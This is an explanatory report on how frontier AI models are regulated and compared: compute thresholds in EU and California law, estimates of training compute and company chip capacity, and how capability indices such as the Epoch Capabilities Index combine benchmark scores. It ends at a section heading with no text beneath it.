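Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to disclose more, but mostly not to the public. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how it estimated the compute. The technical documentation must state the computing resources used for training, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine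 developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers may use either of the two main methods, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A reported 1.2 × 10²⁵ could therefore mean anything from 0.84 × 10²⁵ to 1.56 × 10²⁵, so a model reported near the threshold could be on either side of it. This margin is still much narrower than the factor of 3 that Epoch allows for its best grade. These rules do not require developers to publish their estimates.

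The public does get a summary of the training data, but it gives the size only in broad bands. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that xAI's summary places the model in the largest band for text, images, audio and video. It also finds that the bands often group very different models together. The top band provides at best a minimum number of tokens for the compute formula, and the number of active parameters is still missing.

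California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about their models, and large developers must also publish a safety framework, but neither group has to publish the compute figure. By Epoch's estimates, Llama 3.1 405B exceeds only the European threshold, Grok 4 exceeds both, and DeepSeek-V3 is below both.

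Both thresholds will catch more models as training runs grow. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. In May 2025 it projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the European threshold, which dates from 2023, but that it had not committed to doing so.

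## Using compute to judge how capable today's models are

Both laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. That was reasonable when the EU chose its threshold in 2023, because the best models were mostly the ones trained with the most compute. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI, and each generation was clearly better than the last. Epoch AI also found that the training compute of frontier models across the industry grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018.

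Compute predicts capability best when little else differs between models. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters but were probably trained in much the same way. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used them to estimate how benchmark performance rises with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and it improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as that trend predicts.

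This seems to contradict the low compute figure that Epoch once estimated from GPT-4.5's scores. The likely explanation is that Epoch's curves included models more efficient than Llama 3, so GPT-4.5 could match the Llama trend and still look weak beside newer models. Any such curve also goes out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given score fell by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would match one from two years earlier that had used 9 × 10²⁶.

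### GPT-5 and the larger model before it

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. If so, it was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch had no disclosed totals to compare, so it based its estimate on what OpenAI stood to gain from each kind of training and what the company could afford.

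The gain came from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Around September 2024, developers found that tripling their small post-training budget could help at least as much as tripling their far larger pre-training budget. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

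OpenAI also lacked the chips to continue its old pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article from late 2025, puts the compute for a GPT-5 on the old trend at 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000. Another estimate in the article suggests that 44% of OpenAI's compute was serving users, which would have left 280,000 chips, or 80,000 for experiments during the run. The run would have taken nearly five months on 200,000 H100s at 40% utilization.

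GPT-4.5 had already been difficult to train and expensive to offer. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for it. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. OpenAI had good reason to apply the new methods to a smaller model and release it quickly, because competitors were catching up.

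Grok 4 had the largest training run on Epoch's public record, but Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If their compute had grown fivefold a year, as it did for the very largest runs, it would have reached about 56 times GPT-4's. Progress in capability still sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

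This does not mean that pre-training had stopped working. Reinforcement learning gave developers more for their money because they had spent so little on it. By one estimate that Epoch cites, they could increase that spending tenfold every four months, from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. Further increases would then cost as much as a larger pre-training run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since been released, but the prediction is hard to check because outsiders have little data on how companies trained closed models after early 2025.

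Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when it answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reason through 100,000. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one doesn't, but the model's training compute is the same. The o3 preview relied on heavy computation of this kind to score 25% on FrontierMath.

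### Evidence from 2026 that size still helps

According to Renascence, a site for customer-experience professionals, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that the company had begun training Gemini 4 and needed much larger base models for its next big advance. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October that Google was making the first of the new models widely available.

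Argon scored above the trend on Google's internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google credited this to more compute and organizational investment. Google knows its own compute figures, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But "more compute" could mean a larger pre-training run, more reinforcement learning or more experiments, and organizational investment is a separate cause. Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was also a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

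The evidence suggests that more compute still improves a model if the methods stay the same, but methods now differ enough that training compute, even if known exactly, is a poor way to rank competing models.

### Estimating how much compute each company uses

Because developers disclose so little about individual models, trackers estimate how much compute each company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to that of an Nvidia H100. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

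| Developer | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Meaning of its power figure, mix of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | DeepMind's share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power figure comes from a competitor |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | The lab's share of Meta's chips |
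| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Smaller sites and rented chips |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert this power into a number of chips. Epoch gives a 90% chance that the figure covers only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other overheads, the power available for computing is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales, and that they took half a quarter to two quarters to start running.

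A chip from the H100's generation draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A newer Blackwell chip draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. At Epoch's estimated mix of 1.48 older chips for each Blackwell, one megawatt supports about 945 H100-equivalents, so 1,900 megawatts supports about 1.8 million. The full model also accounts for OpenAI's oldest chips and possible errors in the power figure, which lowers the median to 1.74 million.

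Spending provides a check. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, from which Epoch gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The same comparison for the end of 2024 is less tidy, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch prefers the power method because annual spending has to be converted into a rate for a single date and then divided by an uncertain rental price. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, spending was the main evidence available:

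$3.58 billion a year ÷ ($1.95 an hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% range for that estimate is 145,000 to 298,000.

Anthropic's figure for 2025 rests on weaker evidence. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may have arisen because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Epoch gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch's study of an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, found about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which rules out a very low total.

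For Google and Meta, the hard part is working out how much of their compute goes to each use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that runs Gemini for business customers, but much of it serves other companies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, criticizes Google for selling large amounts of compute to Gemini's competitors on long contracts that give it no way to reclaim the compute for DeepMind.

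The size of a training run is hard to infer from a company's total computing capacity, even when that capacity is known precisely. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. Running for 120 days at 40% utilization, a tenth of its end-2025 fleet would produce about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and half the fleet would produce 3.6 × 10²⁷.

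Capacity doesn't predict rank very well either. Anthropic had roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's compute by these medians, but in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the capability index and GPT-6 Astra at 166. At 14 points a year, that gap is less than two months of progress.

### Filings, chip sales and construction sites

Securities filings are more up to date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, more than 20 times its spending in all of 2023. But the amount of compute a dollar buys varies. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its operating loss that quarter. Epoch AI had already noted a 30% rise in the hourly price of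 chips by May. If spending quadruples while prices rise 30%, the compute it buys grows about 3.1-fold.

The world's total stock of AI chips can be estimated from chipmakers' filings. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses prices and comments from earnings calls to divide the company's revenue among its products and estimate how many chips of each type it sold. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Of these, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

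Trackers can also monitor data centers using satellite images, which show construction progress, and permits, which often list the planned power supply. The 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold only about 44% of the world's AI compute, but this method is best at finding the largest sites, which matter most for training.

### Did growth slow from 7 months to 9?

Using sales estimates from January 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every 7 months. On 29 October it published a figure of 2.5-fold a year, doubling every 9 months. The difference suggests that the industry slowed sharply during 2026.

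The 7-month and 9-month trends both describe the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter. The earlier page's trend comes from quarterly sales, although its opening words, "Total available computing capacity", suggest the stock of all chips in use. The trends cover different periods, with the 7-month trend starting in 2022 and the 9-month trend in 2024. Adding up the chips in the earlier data, from January, gives quarterly totals from 2024 onward, so a trend starting in 2024 can be calculated from that data too.

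| Quarter | Chips sold (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 1.12 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.72 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 |

An exponential trend through these seven totals grows 2.7-fold a year, doubling every 8.3 months. Changing the starting date therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the revision. The rest must come from the quarters added since January and any corrections to earlier quarters.

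Growth did slow, but around the start of 2024. In the January data, sales of Nvidia's and Google's chips, the only ones covered for 2023, rose 5.9-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's H100 was new, and ChatGPT had just set off a rush to buy it. A single trend starting in 2022 averages that surge with the slower growth that followed, so Epoch's 7-month doubling time already overstated current growth when it was published.

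Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which hadn't yet appeared in its reported sales. A week after the 9-month figure came out, Epoch AI reported that shipments of Google's chips by its supplier Broadcom had doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the next revision could easily show faster growth.

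The newest quarter in any vintage needs particular care. In the January data, the last quarter of 2025 adds up to only 1.5 million, because the Nvidia figures stop on 26 October and AMD's are missing. A plot of that total would wrongly show sales falling by 60%.

Similar figures for other quantities add to the confusion. Epoch AI reported in June that the record for the largest data center was doubling every 7 months, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems was doubling every 9 months. An older Epoch AI series covers the stock of Nvidia chips.

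| Quantity | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 9 months | 2019–2025 |
| Computing power of all Nvidia chips in use | 10 months | Since 2019 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |

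Training compute can't double every 5 months indefinitely while the supply of new chips doubles every 9 months. Developers have kept up this pace so far by training for longer and using a growing share of the world's chips for their largest runs.

### From new chips to a released model

A model released in December 2026 reflects hardware decisions made much earlier. If its developer spent four months on training and two on final testing, training began in June, on chips probably sold by the first quarter of the year. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so if the developer used a new one, construction began around the middle of 2024. Chips sold this autumn will mostly affect models released in the second half of 2027 if developers also need time for experiments, or a few months earlier if they don't.

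Google may have been quicker. Argon reached general release less than three months after Pichai announced that Gemini 4 was in training, though training may have begun well before then, and he may have meant a larger model in the family.

New chips can make an existing model more useful much sooner, because the model can reason for longer or more copies of it can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents miss much of the difference because they measure only arithmetic speed, while agents also depend on memory and the links between chips.

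The company estimates are a year old, and the ranking of the five companies may well have changed since then. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, but OpenAI's own compute typically grows by more than that factor in a year. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's first Memphis data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is a quarter of what Anthropic had in December 2025 and about half of what SpaceXAI had.

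Anthropic's third-quarter spending is more recent, but it doesn't show how much went to training Fable 5.2 rather than serving customers. Chip sales don't distinguish between developers. Data-center records can at least set limits on the size of a training run. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to produce 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. That is ten times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, so a much larger run is now physically possible, whether or not anyone has finished one. Benchmark scores are much better evidence than any of these figures for comparing the models that people can use this month.

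## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Few tests work well for both old and new models. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which has competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K is now too easy to separate frontier models, and OTIS Mock AIME was too hard to show much about GPT-4. An index can still put the two models on one scale, because other models took both tests and their scores show how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is.

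The statistical method for combining benchmarks is item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. It originated in education, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI models, and the adapted method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded that research and some of its staff took part, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights.

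### From scores to a single scale

The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

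| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty level, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range of capability.

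Before fitting anything, Epoch rescales the scores so that blind guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. Epoch also adjusts for faulty questions when their share is known, as it did with the first version of FrontierMath.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, since none of them is known in advance. In a made-up example, two tests both have a slope of 0.2. Model A scores 50% on the easier test, model B scores 80% on the easier test and 20% on the harder one, and model C scores 50% on the harder one. A score of 50% puts a model's capability at the test's difficulty. A score of 80% puts it ln(0.8/0.2)/0.2, or about 7 points, above that difficulty, and a score of 20% puts it about 7 points below. B is therefore about 7 points above A, and C is about 7 points above B, which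 puts C about 14 points above A although they have no test in common. Because this comparison depends on B, an error in either of B's scores would change the estimated gap between A and C, so real fits need many such linking models.

Benchmark scores determine only the models' relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all the distances between them while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Ho and colleagues' raw scale, those models were at 1.81 and 2.65, so one raw unit equals about 24 index points. GPT-4's raw value of 1.60 converts to 125, close to the 125.7 in the first published index.

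Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit. It starts with a very wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty, then gives more weight to the combinations that best predict the observed scores. A model's index is the average of the resulting distribution. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so if the assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance the true value lies inside. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so researchers can use the ECI to test whether compute predicts capability.

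The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Uncertainty about them appears instead in the other models' positions, and the effect grows with distance from the anchors. Suppose new test results would have raised GPT-5 from 150 to 151. Epoch keeps it at 150 by multiplying every gap between models by 20/21. A model at 170 then drops to 168.1, even though its benchmark scores haven't changed.

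### What one more test does to a new model

Turning the formula around gives the capability that a single score implies:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose a new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 49% on WeirdML.

| Benchmark | Calculation | Implied capability |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21 | 149.9 |
| WeirdML | 145.4 + ln(0.49/0.51)/0.08 | 144.9 |

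The simple average is 147.4, but the two scores don't deserve equal weight. Epoch estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. If both have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for a model scoring 50%, the standard error of the implied capability is about 2.1 points for ARC-AGI and 5.0 for WeirdML, where a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared error gives ARC-AGI about 5.6 times as much influence:

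(5.6 × 149.9 + 144.9) / 6.6 ≈ 149.1

If the ARC-AGI score arrives first, the second result lowers the model by about a point. If the WeirdML score arrives first, the model starts at 145 and then jumps by four points, which is more than three months of progress at the recent rate for frontier models. The 90% interval barely narrows when WeirdML is added to ARC-AGI, from about 3.5 points on either side to 3.2. (All this treats the difficulties and slopes as known. In the real fit they are uncertain too.)

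Epoch would not publish an index for this model yet, because a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count. Epoch previously required four scores of any size. The stricter rule makes sense because scores near the ends of the range contain little information about capability. Under the same noise assumption, a score of 95% contains roughly a quarter as much information as a score of 50%.

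Even with four good scores, one new result can noticeably change a model's index. If four equally informative tests put a model at 150 on average and a fifth implies 160, the index rises to 152. If the model already had 19 such tests, the same result would raise it only to 150.5. The earliest results are also a biased sample, because short question-and-answer tests are quicker to run than long agentic ones. The first index for a new model is therefore most reliable when the quick tests agree with the slower ones, which nobody can check until the slower ones have been run.

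Epoch AI's figures from 1 September 2026 include some very uncertain entries. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so it could have been well behind the leading models of its time or among them. The top four models were within 1.5 points of one another: Claude Fable 5 (162.5), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). Fable 5's interval alone ran from 159.3 to 165.8. The order may still be known when intervals overlap, because the models share some errors. If Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of a hard test, for example, every model that did well on it has too high a score. Even so, a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

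### How the scores of old models change

Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so a model's value can change even when that model has not been retested. The table compares the launch data, whose newest model dates from 29 September 2025, with the data of 1 September 2026. At launch, Epoch gave a model a separate value for each setting it tested, such as medium or high reasoning effort, and the table uses the highest of these.

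| Model | Settings listed at launch | Index at launch | Index, 1 September 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
| o3 | 2 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 140.6 | 144.4 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |

At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.4 points behind Grok 4. Eleven months later the two were level. Neither model had changed.

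The pattern in the table probably comes from a change in how Epoch handles models with more than one setting. Epoch now publishes a single value per model and uses the highest score on each benchmark across all settings, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Models with only one setting could not gain from this, and they moved by about a point or less, while models with two settings rose by about 3 to 4 points. Other things changed as well, but it is hard to see what else would make the two groups differ so much.

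Taking the highest score is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do at its best, but it has the same upward bias as a developer's best-of-all-settings score. If five settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. For a model near the middle of the range, that adds roughly half an ECI point on a test as steep as ARC-AGI and more than a full point on one like WeirdML. Developers release some models with six effort levels and others with one, so the bias doesn't cancel out when models are compared.

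The set of tests has also grown, from 39 at launch to 41 around June 2026 and 59 by September. New tests revise old models' scores directly, when those models get results on them, and indirectly, by changing the estimated difficulty of the old tests. Ho and colleagues warn that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because hardly any model does well on them at first, so the fit has data only from the flat bottom of the curve. If Epoch later lowers such a test's difficulty from 170 to 167, a model whose index rested mainly on a 50% score on that test could lose up to 3 points.

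Corrections to a test, such as FrontierMath's, can move old models in a similar way.

Finally, Epoch changed its statistical method. In September, it calculated its intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data; it adopted the Bayesian fit described above later. The change may have moved the scores of some old models, but the one archived value that could show this is ambiguous. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a web page that charts Epoch's data, put GPT-4 at 122 in November, about 4 points below Epoch's September figure. That would be a large revision for a model that is three and a half years old, though still within its September interval of 120.8 to 130.1. But Globaia may have plotted the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by mistake, which Epoch lists separately and scored at 121.9 in September.

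Globaia has Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, so the gain since GPT-4 is 52 points if GPT-4 starts at 122 and 48 points if it starts at 126. Both values should come from the same vintage and the same named version of each model.

### A weighted average with numbered versions

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is much simpler. It is a weighted average of test scores, and the company chooses the weights. The index currently uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

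| Category (25% each) | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); a hard subset of CritPt v2 (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers (15%); HLE-Diamond (10%) |

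A 10-point increase on FrontierCode raises the index by 1.5 points. AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its graders mostly compare pairs of submissions, which produces a chess-style rating. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a 200-point increase in the rating also raises the index by 1.5 points. It freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that models added later don't change it.

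The two indices treat gains at high scores differently. In a weighted average, a rise from 90% to 95% on a test counts as much as a rise from 40% to 45%. Under the ECI's formula, with ARC-AGI's slope, the first rise implies 3.6 points of extra capability and the second implies 1.0. A weighted average also can't handle missing tests the way the ECI does, so every model has to take all nine tests or the company has to fill in the missing scores.

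Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index as they saturate. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, as VentureBeat reported. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond. One version in 2025 lasted a single day, and the index has had nine numbered versions in 2026, four of which began in September. Some of the 2026 versions changed the tests, while others changed only the AI models used as judges or how the company calculates ratings.

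Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, was the largest change to the index since January. It added two tests and upgraded three. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers make up most of the index, at 60%. The four tests that carried over unchanged have 35% of the weight. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Astra's score matches the figure on its model page that matched neither of the September vintages.

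In August, the older Claude Opus 5 had led with 63. Anyone who charted that score alongside Opus 5.5's 58 would conclude that Anthropic's models had become worse. No formula can correct the chart by converting old scores to new ones. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were tied in the version used at Astra's launch but six points apart a week later, so the formula would have to convert the same old score into two different new ones.

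The same release widened the apparent gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one from 3 points to 12. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, though its weights were not yet public. The gap probably widened because the new tests are harder and more private, and open models do worse on such tests. CAISI also found this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own unpublished benchmarks.

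Most older models have no version 5 score. Until November, Globaia used the Intelligence Index for its chart of progress since 2023, but it then switched to the ECI because only the newest models had been re-scored for version 5. Artificial Analysis evidently anticipated this problem, as it launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale. The Intelligence Index remains useful for choosing among current models if all the scores come from the same version. Raschka's gallery software enforces this condition by checking the exact model and index version before it updates a score.

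### One number for several skills

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. They made this assumption for simplicity and then checked how well it worked. Models that do well on one kind of test generally do well on others, and their formula, using only a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty and slope, explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40.

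However, the remaining errors follow patterns. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham looked for such patterns in essentially the same data using principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which scores vary most. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The first was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude models.

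When capability has a second dimension, the mix of tests can decide a ranking. Suppose model A is at 165 in coding and 155 in vision, and model B is at 155 in coding and 165 in vision. If all tests are equally informative, equal numbers of coding and vision tests give both models an index of 160. With three coding tests for every vision test, A gets 162.5 and B gets 157.5. The ECI's list of tests in September included FrontierCode, DeepSWE, MirrorCode and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which all involve programming or command-line work. This may be another reason the Claude models in the table of vintages rose the most.

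The obvious remedy is to estimate several skills per model. Statisticians have long had multidimensional versions of item response theory, in which each test draws on each skill to a different extent. But these need more data than the ECI had at launch, when it rested on 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. With one skill, there are 147 capabilities, 39 difficulties and 39 slopes to estimate, which leaves about five scores per unknown. With four skills, there would be 783 unknowns and only about 1.4 scores per unknown. Many different arrangements of skills would then fit about equally well, and the analyst would have to choose among them with extra assumptions, such as that each new release in a family is usually better than the last.

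Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It explains that a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160, and less well elsewhere. The separate indices are noisier than the general one because a model needs only two scores between 5% and 95% in a field to get a value. Even so, the software engineering index is probably more useful than the general index to a buyer who wants a coding model. The separate indices are most clearly useful for highly specialized models, which can have a low general index despite being excellent at one thing.

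### Whether ten points always mean the same

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but they can't establish that those two gaps are equal, because the size of a gap depends on the curve that the statistician chose to link capability to scores.

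It is easy to build a rival scale that fits the data equally well. Let Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a value of 1, and let the value double with every 10 ECI points. GPT-5 is then at 4, and a model with an ECI of 170 is at 16. If *X* is a model's capability on this scale and *d* is a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is

*X*ᵏ / (*X*ᵏ + *d*ᵏ), where *k* = 10 × slope / ln 2

This formula gives exactly the same prediction as Epoch's for every model on every test, so no benchmark result could show which of the two scales is right. On the ECI, the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is as large as the step from GPT-5 to a model scoring 170. On the rival scale, the second step is four times as large as the first. Steady progress on the ECI is exponential progress on the rival scale.

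On any one test, each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed amount. Ten extra points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML. These figures describe only success on test questions, so a model with eight times the odds isn't necessarily eight times as useful, or better by the same amount in any other sense. The formula also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape. If newer tests have differently shaped curves, the fit will stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

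Epoch concedes part of this. It notes that other quantities people care about need not be linear in the ECI, and gives METR's time horizon as an example: at the index's launch, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. A straight line on Epoch's chart is thus an exponential curve on METR's. (METR's results are now one of the ECI's 59 inputs, so some agreement between the two is built in.)

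Several useful conclusions don't depend on equal intervals. Stretching or compressing parts of the scale doesn't change the order of the models, the scores that the index predicts on particular tests, or delays measured in time. If a company's best model reaches a level that a competitor reached seven months earlier, it is still seven months behind. An abrupt change of pace would also still appear after any smooth change of scale, but a sudden shift in the mix of tests could produce a false one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checks for this by comparing the ECI with other measures. Unequal intervals are most likely to distort comparisons of rates far apart on the scale, such as a claim that models improved twice as fast in 2026 as in 2023.

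### Who chooses the tests

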